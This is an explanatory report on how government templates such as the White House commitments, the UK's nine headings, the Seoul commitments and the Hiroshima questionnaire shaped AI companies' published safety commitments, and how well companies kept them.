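# How government-requested templates shape what AI companies commit to on safety

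## What is a government template, and how could it shape what a company promises?

In September 2023 the UK government asked several leading AI companies to set out their safety policies under nine headings. Meta (2023) wrote only "See response above" under the heading on monitoring models for misuse after release. The response above described how users and outside researchers can report faults.

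A template is a list of headings, commitments or questions that a government or international body gives companies to sign or answer, such as the UK's nine headings. The body that issues the list is the requester, and each heading is a category. Since 2023, governments have relied on such lists for much of what they know about AI companies' safety work, mostly without a law requiring companies to answer. So it matters how much of an answer results from the list and how much the company would have written anyway.

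Companies reply with a mixture of commitments, which state what they will do, and disclosures, which state what they do now or have already done. In its reply to the UK, Meta committed that it "will limit access" to its unreleased frontier model weights to staff whose jobs require it. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. OpenAI (2023), answering the same request, disclosed that it pays outsiders between $200 and $20,000 for reporting security flaws. Outsiders can investigate a disclosure immediately, but they have to wait to see whether a company keeps a commitment.

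Most templates concern frontier AI. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a paper that accompanied the companies' answers, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition is relative, so a model can be frontier AI at its release but not two years later.

A frontier safety framework is a company document that names the dangerous abilities the company tests for and says what the company will do if a model has them. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company says it will add safeguards or stop. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, found these thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025)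 quotes one of Anthropic's thresholds, the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### The four main exercises

| Exercise | Date | Requester | Form | Companies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023, with later rounds in September 2023 and July 2024 | White House | Pledge to keep eight commitments | 7, later 16 | None; to last until regulation covers the same issues |
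| UK request | September 2023 | UK government | Nine open headings | 7 | Before the Bletchley summit of 1–2 November 2023 |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | Pledge that includes publishing a safety framework | 16, later 20 | The Paris summit of February 2025 |
| Hiroshima framework | February 2025; version 2.0 in May 2026 | OECD, for the G7 | Questionnaire | 25 reports in the first round | 15 April 2025 for first reports, then any time |

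The company counts need some care because the lists grew over time and some figures count pledges to report rather than submitted reports. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists seven signers in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple ten months later. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the Seoul list just before its deadline (MLex, 2025). For the Hiroshima framework, OECD (2025) named thirteen companies that had pledged to complete the questionnaire at its launch, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page counts 25 reports from the first round. By May 2026, more than 50 companies had pledged to report (OECD, 2026).

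The form of a template matters as much as the subjects it covers. A company that signs a pledge adopts the requester's wording. Every company in a given round of the White House commitments promised the same things in the same words, so readers learn nothing about any of them by comparing their pledges, and the useful evidence is what each company did or published afterwards. The UK's open headings let companies write their own text at any length. The Seoul commitments combined the two approaches, since signers accepted common wording and each also committed to producing a document of its own. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from the UK and Republic of Korea governments, contains the full text. The Hiroshima questionnaire turns the eleven actions in the G7's code of conduct for AI developers into structured questions, because the OECD wanted answers that readers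 could compare.

### Content, omissions and specificity

A template could change which subjects a company covers in its answer. A company that has never written publicly about auditing its training data may write a few paragraphs on it because a government has supplied the heading. If this effect is strong, different companies' answers to the same template should cover mostly the same subjects, and those subjects should change when the headings change.

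A template could also change what a company's answer leaves out. A safety subject can be missing because nobody asked about it or because the company did not reply. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, Soares and Gray (2023) called most of the UK's headings reasonable but complained that independent risk assessment was not among them. (The UK's accompanying paper did mention independent audits, but as one practice under the heading on capability scaling.) Readers can therefore infer little about a company from its not mentioning independent risk assessment. Meta's "See response above" is different because the government did ask about that subject.

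A template's scope can also lead to omissions. The July 2023 version of the White House commitments covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time meant more powerful than GPT-4 or Claude 2. Under a literal reading, a company could keep every promise without applying any of them to the products it was already selling. Wang and colleagues note that the September version instead used the signer's own most advanced model as the point of comparison.

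The remaining effect is on specificity, meaning how far an outsider could check a statement because it names an action, a number, a date, a threshold or a responsible person. Two sentences from the UK exercise, both written under the heading on research into AI's risks, show the range. Meta wrote that it was making "substantial investments in improving AI research, including interdisciplinary research on addressing AI risk". It is hard to think of a fact that would make this false. OpenAI wrote that it planned to dedicate "20% of the compute we had secured by June 2023" to Superalignment, its team for keeping control of AI systems much smarter than people. This sentence gives an amount of computing power, a baseline date and a named team, and the surrounding text names the team's two leaders and sets a four-year goal.

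The heading was the same for both companies, so it can't explain the difference between their answers. It might still have made both answers more or less specific than they would otherwise have been.

Even the OpenAI sentence was harder to check than it looks. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that it never received anything close to that share. One of them said that OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The newsletter Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, put the team's actual share at about 1–2%. Outsiders can use a number to judge whether a promise was broken, but they still need access to the facts, and in this case they got it only through journalists, who relied on insiders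 and internal documents.

Governments can ask companies to be specific. The UK's paper recommended thresholds precise enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had crossed one, and the Seoul text has a similar, shorter line. The White House commitments had nothing so exact. Wang and colleagues found the wording so often vague that they had to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company. Newer company documents are more detailed, though the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading developers' frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds".

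### Why cause is hard to show

When a company's answer closely matches a template, the template may have shaped the answer, or companies may have shaped the template, since they helped draft the White House, UK and Hiroshima templates. If a government collects what companies already do, turns it into headings and sends the headings back, the answers will match very well. On the day of the Seoul summit, OpenAI described the new commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken". That may well be true, and if so, OpenAI's signature is poor evidence that the template changed anything at the company.

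Public pressure may also have influenced both the government and the companies. The UK government's press release announcing the companies' answers, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, also reported a survey in nine countries. A majority in each country, from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore, wanted independent experts to test powerful AI. The survey doesn't show that public opinion had any effect, but it does mean that ministers and companies faced the same public and might have chosen similar topics without either copying the other.

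Wang and colleagues found that early signers of the White House commitments tended to score higher on keeping them. Those companies may have scored higher because they had more time to act on the commitments, or because the White House first approached the companies with the largest safety teams, which would have scored well anyway. No comparable group of frontier developers went without a request, so nobody can say what a company would have published without one. Wang and colleagues recommend that signers report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether they changed course.

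### Four tests

In place of an experiment there are four comparisons, each of which catches something that the others miss.

One way to test whether a template shaped a statement is to look at what the company had published before the request. This can rule out the template as the statement's origin. OpenAI announced its 20% promise in July 2023, two months before the UK government asked for anything, so the UK's heading can only have led the company to repeat the most checkable sentence in its research answer. A commitment that first appears after a request is much weaker evidence that the template caused it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counted three Seoul signers with detailed policies before the summit (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), compared with twelve companies with published frameworks by the end of 2025. The Seoul template could explain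 that growth, but companies could also have been imitating their rivals or preparing for laws in the EU and California. Timing can mislead too, since companies often know that a request is coming. The first frontier safety framework appeared in September 2023, the same month as the UK's request, and the dates alone don't show whether the two were connected.

A second comparison sets what the requester asked against what the company left unanswered. Every blank is a counterexample to the idea that categories determine content. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the frameworks, names six Seoul signers, including Mistral AI, that had not published one. A blank doesn't show why the company left it. The company may do nothing in that area, or it may do a great deal and keep it secret, which is reasonable when the subject is security. In Wang and colleagues' scoring, a zero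 likewise means that they found insufficient public evidence, not that the company does nothing.

Text that a company volunteers is also decent evidence that it would write some things regardless of the template. The UK government explained its heading on training data as a way to find and remove material that could make a model more dangerous. OpenAI used part of its answer to describe how website owners and artists can keep their work out of its training data. That material came from OpenAI's own concerns, or from those of its critics, and the heading only provided a place to put it. Deciding what counts as volunteered is difficult, because a heading as broad as "research on risks posed by AI" covers almost anything. A company that volunteers nothing may have had nothing to add, or it may have stopped at the last question.

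The last comparison follows a single company through several templates, which holds its size, products and general attitude roughly constant. Recurring text suggests that the company is reusing stock material. Meta pasted nearly the same passage about the White House commitments under four of the UK's nine headings, so part of its response to the UK repeated what it had already agreed with the US government. Differences between a company's documents are more interesting. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, warns that the company's own Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". OpenAI therefore keeps a document shaped by the law's terms alongside one that uses its own.

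But companies can change between answering one template and the next. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), prepared for the Paris summit, came fifteen months after its answer to the UK, and in that time OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team. If the two documents treat that team's research differently, the change at the company is probably a better explanation than the template. The comparison works best on answers written close together in time, but there are few of these.

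The most convincing evidence of a template's influence would be a company addressing a subject under a requester's heading after publishing nothing about it before, then omitting it when answering a different template a few months later.

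## Where did the categories come from?

Most of the categories in the later templates come from the White House commitments that leading companies made in July 2023. When the UK government published its paper on safety processes that October, it credited six of its nine areas to those commitments. It added the other three: responsible capability scaling, monitoring for misuse, and controls on training data. Responsible capability scaling means setting capability thresholds in advance and preparing to pause if the matching safeguards aren't ready.

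The UK government reduced the White House list from eight items to six. It combined sharing information with other companies and reporting publicly on what models can do under one heading. It also dropped a commitment that wasn't really about safety, to build AI that helps with "society's greatest challenges", such as climate change and cancer. Three days after the UK's paper, the G7 published the Hiroshima code of conduct.

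### The four lists compared

The table uses each document's own numbering. The Seoul text opens with a paragraph in which signers affirm a list of "current best practices", and eight numbered commitments follow. A dash means a list has no item on the subject. Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully.

| Category | White House, July 2023 | UK request, September 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Outcome |
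|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and red teaming | 1 | 2 | 1 | Opening list; I | Persists |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 2 | 3 | 4 | Opening list; VII | Persists |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 4 | 6 | Opening list; III | Persists |
| Outside reports of vulnerabilities | 4 | 5 | 2 | Opening list | Persists |
| Identifying AI-generated content | 5 | 6 | 7 | Opening list | Persists |
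| Public reports on models' abilities and limits | 6 | 3 | 3 | Opening list | Persists |
| Research on risks | 7 | 7 | 8 | Opening list | Persists |
| AI for society's problems | 8 | – | 9 | Opening list | Missing only from the UK list |
| Capability scaling and thresholds | – | 1 | – | II–IV | UK and Seoul only |
| Monitoring for misuse | – | 8 | 2 | – | Disappears at Seoul |
| Training data | – | 9 | 11 | – | Disappears at Seoul |
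| Internal governance | – | Part of 1 | 5 | VI | Becomes its own item |
| Technical standards | Part of 2 | – | 10 | Part of V | Its own item once |
| Explaining outsiders' role in checking | – | Part of 1 | – | VIII | Its own item once |

Seven of the eight White House categories appear in all four lists, and much of the wording came with them. In the full White House commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), signers promise a programme against insider threats "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". The same phrase is in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Under both texts, companies should test whether a model could help with cyberattacks, and both add the caveat that such abilities have defensive uses and "might be appropriate to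 include in a system". It is hard to believe that two groups of officials wrote that caveat independently, even if each could have decided on its own that AI companies should do red teaming.

The borrowing is even clearer at Seoul, where the UK and Republic of Korea governments put all eight White House commitments into one sentence, in their original order.

A category that persists in the table can cover quite different subjects from one template to the next. The White House asked companies to consider bias in their testing, public reports and research, and also mentioned privacy. The Seoul text contains neither word, and its signers promise research on "societal risks" without saying which ones. The G7 governments instead added disinformation, human rights and copyright.

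The White House wanted its list of commitments to spread to other countries. Its fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists twenty governments it had already consulted about the commitments, including the UK, Japan and South Korea, which all led later exercises. The White House also wanted the commitments to "support and complement" the G7's work and the UK summit.

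Microsoft and Inflection AI also supported extending the White House commitments internationally. In *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*, Microsoft hoped that the list would inform talks on an international code of conduct. When the G7 finished its code, Inflection AI, in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, praised it for building on the White House commitments and "ensuring they operate not just in the US but globally". A company that has signed one list has a reason to want the next one to be similar.

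### Who drafted the White House commitments?

In May 2023 the White House called in the chief executives of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic and told the companies to come back in a month with ideas for rules to govern their industry. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico profile of Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff in charge of the administration's AI strategy, is the most detailed account. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document "laying out what the firms might agree to". In June, during this process, Fortune (2023) reported that top officials were meeting two or three times a week about AI and that the administration wanted commitments from private companies.

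Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, gave much the same account a year later on a Washington AI Network (2024) podcast. He said the White House raised the need for commitments in May and then "worked with them [the companies] on those commitments" until July. His description of the companies as partners in the drafting is more believable because officials had good reason to present the commitments as concessions from the industry.

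The companies described the process differently. Meta told the UK government that the commitments were "built with input from leading AI companies". Microsoft called them "crafted by the Biden-Harris administration", though it also thanked the president for bringing the industry together to "hammer out concrete steps". OpenAI, in *Moving AI governance forward*, called the process "coordinated by the White House". These descriptions are compatible, and at least two suited the company's purpose, since Meta was arguing that it had been doing these things for years and Microsoft was complimenting the president. We can't tell from them who proposed which commitment.

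There are clues about where individual items came from. According to the White House fact sheet, the companies asked for another meeting after May on cybersecurity threats and best practices, so they probably welcomed the commitment to secure model weights. Buchanan credited civil society with the idea of transparency reports.

The commitment on identifying AI-generated content seems more likely to have come from the government. Reed told Politico that he worried about AI's effect on "our ability to tell what's real and what's not", and that voice cloning kept him up at night. The commitment covers audio and images but not text. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O’Brien noted that marking AI-written text is technically difficult, but they couldn't tell whether that was why the commitment left it out. Reed also said the president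 hoped AI would improve weather forecasting and help detect cancer. The eighth commitment includes climate change and early cancer detection among its examples.

The omissions suggest that the text was negotiated. Ee and O'Brien found nothing explicit on how red-teaming results should affect a decision to release a model, and nothing on when a company should let the public download its weights. Meta had released the weights of some of its most advanced models, while most of the other signers were much more reluctant to release theirs. A document that all seven companies would sign could therefore hardly take a side on releasing weights.

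One commitment may have described a plan that some companies already had. Signers promised to establish or join a forum for sharing safety standards. Five days after the announcement, the four companies that had attended the May meeting (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) launched the Frontier Model Forum for this purpose. Companies seldom set up a joint organisation in five days, so these four had probably been planning it while they discussed the commitments.

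Companies outside the early talks had less chance to shape the list. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR (2023) that established firms "can kind of game it to benefit them" while newcomers have no say. The July text did change somewhat when eight more companies joined in September. Besides the new scope clause, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for this second group, adds a sentence recognising that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. Officials may have added it because the new signers had more varied businesses, but the categories were already settled by then.

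### Who drafted the other three?

The UK government wrote that it had worked with companies, research institutes, academics and civil society throughout the drafting of its paper. It called the paper a "potential menu". Some practices on the menu were already in use at AI companies, while others were only being discussed by researchers and campaigners. Ministers later told the UK Parliament that they had gathered feedback from hundreds of UK stakeholders before the summit. Neither statement links a particular heading to a particular contributor.

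The companies had the UK's headings before the public did. In *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*, Anthropic dates its letter answering all nine headings to 5 October, three weeks before the government published its paper. So the published paper can't have prompted Anthropic's answers, although officials may have shared drafts of it.

Governments seem to have had more control over the Hiroshima code. According to the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*, the EU and the other G7 members drew on a survey of stakeholders to develop a set of principles, which they then turned into the code. But much of the code's text comes from the White House commitments, so some of the companies' input from the summer reached the G7 indirectly.

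Industry had a more direct part in the questionnaire that the OECD later based on the code. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), businesses, academics, civil society groups and research institutes contributed to a first draft. Twenty organisations from ten countries then tested it between July and September 2024. The testers included AI developers, as well as AI compliance and auditing firms, which stood to gain business from more reporting. Business at OECD, the group that represents business at the OECD, describes the OECD as "informed by leading AI developers" in this work in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025).

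The OECD also planned to compare its draft with existing reporting frameworks so that companies wouldn't have to answer the same question twice. Overlap between templates was therefore partly deliberate. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists the seven sections of the finished questionnaire. None is solely about training data or technical standards, although the code had an action for each.

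The drafting of the Seoul commitments is the least documented of the four. The UK government announced that it and South Korea had "secured" them from sixteen companies, the same word that the White House had used ten months earlier. The text itself gives a better idea of where they came from. In its 2023 paper the UK government had listed seven practices under responsible capability scaling, and six of them have counterparts among the numbered Seoul commitments:

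- assessing risks before and during development (I)
- setting thresholds (II)
- planning safeguards for each threshold (III)
- stopping if the safeguards fall short (IV)
- internal accountability, with some outside checking (VI and VIII)
- sharing details with governments (VII)

The remaining practice, adapting safeguards to different stages of deployment, has no separate Seoul commitment. Most of the 2024 template came from just one of the nine headings in 2023.

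The Seoul versions are sometimes weaker. The UK government had suggested outside verification, such as independent audits, but Seoul signers only have to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". The government had also suggested that companies inform governments when a model reaches a risk threshold. At Seoul this became a general promise to share more detailed information with trusted actors "as appropriate". Companies might ask for changes like these in a negotiation, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

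### The origin of responsible capability scaling

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy's name is so close to the UK heading "responsible capability scaling" that the similarity is probably not a coincidence.

The UK government didn't claim to have invented responsible capability scaling. Its October press release called it a new framework and "something several are already putting into action". The word "several" is puzzling, because OpenAI dates the publication of its own framework to December 2023, and METR's count had reached only three by the Seoul summit. Officials may have known about work that companies hadn't yet published, or they may have described it generously.

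The idea of capability thresholds reached government templates between July and September. The July commitments contain none. Thresholds are meant to fill the gap that Ee and O'Brien identified between testing a model and deciding whether to release it.

Who proposed the idea first is unknown. The UK government may have copied Anthropic, but Anthropic may also have finished its policy knowing that a request was coming. Or both may have taken the idea from outside researchers, since the UK government credits research institutes among its contributors. The dates do rule out the possibility that the government published a new idea in October and companies then adopted it.

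By June 2024 the name had spread. Buchanan, a senior American official, said on the podcast that the Seoul summit was more concrete than Bletchley and had dealt with "responsible scaling policies", using the title of Anthropic's document as the general term for such policies.

Thresholds appear only in the two exercises that the UK government ran or co-ran, not in the White House commitments or the Hiroshima code. The G7, which includes the UK, finished the Hiroshima code in the same week as the UK's paper but left thresholds out. So even if the UK government didn't invent the idea of thresholds, its decision to include them made a difference.

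### Did governments set the agenda?

Neither side can be credited with the whole list, since some categories look like the companies' own and others look like the governments'.

Companies already had reasons to agree to the commitments on security and vulnerability reporting. The White House asked them to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", and any company that has spent heavily on training a model has commercial reasons to do that. They could keep the promise on vulnerabilities by adding AI to their existing programs that paid outsiders for finding bugs. Robert Seamans of New York University thought the companies were probably already doing some of what the White House commitments required. Meta went further and called the whole list an "emerging industry-wide consensus", although a company that wants to avoid new rules would probably say that.

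The categories on AI-generated content and training data, and the material on bias and human rights, seem more likely to have come from governments. Copyright is perhaps the clearest case. AI companies train their models on other people's work, so they had little reason to ask for an action on intellectual property. The G7 included one anyway, though it only "encouraged" companies to follow it.

Of the UK's three additions, capability scaling became the core of the Seoul text, while misuse monitoring and training data controls have no item in it. At least one company had already adopted capability scaling, whereas the UK government presented the other two as going beyond what companies had already promised. This suggests that a category is more likely to last if companies are already acting on it. But three categories is a small sample, and the Seoul commitments were meant for severe risks,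 which might explain why training data controls dropped out. That explains the loss of misuse monitoring less convincingly, since misuse is one of the main ways a severe harm could happen.

The answer also depends on the company. When Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, it agreed to produce a kind of document it had published eight months earlier. Most other signers, such as Samsung Electronics and Naver, had no detailed policy of this kind, so the commitment was a new outside demand for them. In this case a company, or the researchers around it, supplied the content, and governments decided who else had to respond to it. A close match between a template and a company's answer is therefore weak evidence of government influence for the four companies that were at the White House in May 2023, and better evidence for those that received a finished list.

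## Did the wording of the White House commitments affect which ones were kept?

Some of the eight White House commitments are worded much more firmly than others. Companies promised to "publish reports" on new models, which an outsider can look for, but only to "work toward" sharing information. The best available scores don't show that companies kept the firm promises more often than the loose ones. The scores are a weak test of whether wording matters, though, because the researchers could only score what companies had made public.

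### What the companies promised

| Commitment | Key words | What an outsider could check | Only for newer models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red teaming | "developing a multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" | Whether outside experts took part and the tests covered five listed risks | Yes |
| 2. Information sharing | "work toward"; "establish or join a forum" | Membership of a forum | No |
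| 3. Security of model weights | "limiting access"; "insider threat detection program" | Very little, since the work happens inside the company | Yes |
| 4. Outside reports of vulnerabilities | "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" | Whether a programme exists and covers AI | Yes |
| 5. Identifying AI-generated content | "develop robust mechanisms"; "develop tools or APIs" | Whether images and audio carry a mark that a tool can detect | Yes |
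| 6. Public reports | "publish reports for all new significant model public releases" | Whether each report exists and has the listed contents | Yes |
| 7. Research on risks | "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" | Almost nothing | No |
| 8. AI for society's problems | "agree to support research and development" | Almost nothing | No |

Commitment 6 is the most specific. Under the White House text, each report should include the company's safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. An outsider can check whether a report includes each of these. Commitment 7 is the least specific, because almost any AI company could claim to be "advancing AI safety research".

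Some commitments are firm in one place and loose in another. Commitment 2 opens with "work toward" but includes a definite promise to join a forum. Companies don't have to do anything in the forum, since the wording is only that it "can facilitate" the sharing of information about risks. Commitment 5 has a loophole because companies promised to mark content only from systems they introduced after developing a watermark, so a company that takes longer to develop one has fewer products to mark. None of the eight commitments has a number, a threshold or a deadline.

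The scope clause further weakens the firm promises by exempting models no more powerful than the industry's or the signer's existing best. It applies to commitments 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which include nearly everything an outsider could check, but not to the two loosest commitments. Under the September clause, a company that released only smaller and cheaper models from then on would not have to publish reports on any of them.

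The White House also let the September signers promise less on red teaming. The first seven companies promised "significant attention" to five kinds of risk, including a model's ability to copy itself. The September signers promised this only "where relevant to the model’s capabilities and use case".

### How Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies

Wang and colleagues took their 30 indicators from excerpts of the commitments, with two to seven per commitment. Applying them to 16 companies required 480 decisions.

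The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies had published themselves, excluding journalism, leaks and outside analysis. They stopped gathering evidence on 31 December 2024. For indicators that concerned a model, they assessed the company's flagship at that date, so some of the zeros might be excusable under a literal reading of the scope clause. Two of the researchers scored every pair independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest, and attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

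OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Although the companies had promised essentially the same things, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%.

The overall average differs between versions of the paper, though nothing important depends on the difference. The version published at the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, while the abstract on the conference's web page gives 52%.

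The discrepancy on model weight security is bigger. The average is 17% in the published abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference seems to come from the score for Palantir, a data analysis company. The text lists it among eleven companies with zero, but a chart in the longer version of the paper gives it all three points. With a zero for Palantir, the average is 17%.

### Two commitments from text to score

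Commitment 4 is worded fairly specifically. Companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses in their AI systems, or to add AI systems to their existing bug bounty programmes. Wang and colleagues scored each option as a separate indicator. Adobe got one point for adding its image generator, Firefly, to an existing programme. Salesforce cited its own programme but got no points because it didn't specify that the programme covered AI. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got both points. The average score was 34%.

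This scoring is arguably too harsh. The White House wrote "or", so Adobe kept its promise by meeting one of the two indicators, but it still scored only 50%. Eight companies met at least one indicator. If meeting one earns full credit, the score for this commitment rises from 34% to 50%.

The wording also left open what a bounty programme had to cover. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought that even a programme excluding many problems with models "arguably complies with the commitment". At the time, Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards.

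Commitment 7 is much looser. Companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues turned these into four indicators, but they had to set the standards themselves because the text does not indicate what would count as enough.

The researchers gave companies credit for constructive steps on protecting children. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They were stricter on trust and safety, where a company had to name its team and show that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection AI got that point, whereas twelve companies got the one for safety research.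 The promises on trust and safety and on safety research are in the same sentence and are equally vague, so their wording can't explain the difference.

Commitment 7 averaged 55%, compared with 34% for bug bounties. A vague promise is easier to keep, or at least it is easier to find some evidence that a company has kept it.

### Does tighter wording go with higher scores?

The averages for the eight commitments come from the longer version of the paper, except the 17% for weight security, which comes from the abstract. The split into firm and loose commitments is based on the key words above.

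| Commitment | Wording | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated content | Firm | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports | Firm | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks | Loose | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | Mostly loose | 4 | 53% |
| Red teaming | Firm | 3 | 35% |
| AI for society's problems | Loose | 3 | 35% |
| Outside reports of vulnerabilities | Firm | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | Firm | 3 | 17% |

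The five firm commitments average 49% and the three loose ones 48%, so there is basically no difference.

Even this result depends heavily on the top score, 92% for identifying AI-generated content. Wang and colleagues gave full marks on this commitment to companies with no audio or image models, including Anthropic. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%. Without this commitment, the average for firmly worded commitments falls to 38%, ten points below the average for loosely worded ones.

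Eight commitments are too few to settle the question. There are 56 ways to choose three commitments out of eight, so if wording made no difference, the three loose ones would still rank in the bottom three about once in 56 times. Only a result close to that extreme would be convincing. Which commitments count as loose is debatable, and so is the ranking. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier check by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, who found more progress on red teaming than on public reporting, but their own scores are higher for public reporting.

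The individual indicators are more informative. In commitment 6, the White House asked for safety evaluations as firmly as it asked for descriptions of what models can do. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, but only five published safety evaluations and only five published results of adversarial testing. Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score for describing capabilities to market forces, which makes sense because describing what a model can do also advertises it.

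How hard a promise is to keep seems to matter as well. All 16 companies met the indicator for joining a forum because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models. The promise to join a forum was worded more firmly than the promise to "work toward" sharing, but it was also much easier to keep.

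Firm wording can lower a company's score because it gives the company more ways to fail. Adobe red-teamed Firefly but got no point for it because it was unclear which risks the testing covered. Amazon lost a point because the researchers found no evidence that it tested for self-replication.

On the other hand, firm wording makes a gap easier to see. The White House listed self-replication by name, so Stein-Perlman could point out that Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test for it. When Transformer asked, Meta conceded that it ran no specific test and said it assessed models for autonomous cyber capabilities instead. A question about "advancing privacy" would probably not have drawn such a definite answer.

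### Silence and secrecy

Only commitments 1 and 6 required companies to publish anything, and both relied on the same reports. A company that publishes them produces the evidence Wang and colleagues looked for, while a company could protect its model weights perfectly and still score zero. The scoring therefore favours promises that produce public evidence, however firmly they are worded.

Inflection AI's scores show how misleading this can be. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked companies what they had done to keep their commitments. It published the replies in a file that opens with an email from Amazon (Schrantz, 2025). In its reply, Inflection AI said that it encrypted its model weights and restricted them to authorised staff who had passed extra background checks. That account is unverified, but Wang and colleagues had given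 the company zero for weight security. Inflection AI also admitted that it had no formal watermarking system, yet they had given it full marks for identifying AI-generated content, probably because they counted it among the companies with no audio or image models.

Wang and colleagues accept that companies may need to keep security work secret, but they point out that each of the three indicators was met by at least one company. Anthropic mentioned an insider risk programme, while OpenAI and Microsoft described a secure research environment and controls on access. Since these disclosures would not help a thief much, companies have much less reason to hide that a security programme exists than to withhold its details, which they have good reason to do.

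Some companies may have scored zero because a commitment barely applied to their business, not because of secrecy or inaction. Palantir told the Brennan Center that it had "limited exposure" on model weights because developing foundation models isn't a core part of its business. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to a company's role for this reason, but they scored such cases inconsistently. A company with no image models got full marks for watermarking them, while companies that mostly don't develop models could get zero for failing to protect model weights.

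### What the Brennan Center found

The Brennan Center asked companies to go through the commitments by number, so its request became a second template, based on the White House's. Google, Inflection AI and Palantir followed the numbering. Amazon did not, and its reply covers red teaming, bug reports and watermarks but not the security of model weights. On security, Schrantz wrote mainly about protecting customers' data.

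The numbered headings got companies to address more subjects, but companies did not always discuss the specific actions they had promised. Under commitment 3, Google described its security framework and an industry coalition but did not mention insider threats or who could access its model weights. Palantir responded under every heading, including those that hardly applied to it. Its answer on AI-generated content is mostly about tracking where customers' data comes from.

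The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assesses the AI Elections Accord, a set of eight promises that 27 companies signed in Munich in February 2024, rather than the White House commitments. Companies could report their progress in three ways, by answering a letter from Senator Mark Warner, posting on the accord's website or responding to the Brennan Center's own request. About 85% gave the senator some information, but only twelve companies answered the Brennan Center. Across all three, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of their commitments. Many of the reports were too vague to verify. The social media platform X, for example, wrote that its "safety teams remain alert" to manipulation but named no specific mechanism.

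The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) applied more scrutiny to binding phrases such as "by sharing best practices" than to non-binding ones such as "this might include". This was fair to the companies, but it made loosely worded promises easier to score well on, so the ratings can't show whether firm wording improves behaviour. The review also accepted the companies' claims without checking them.

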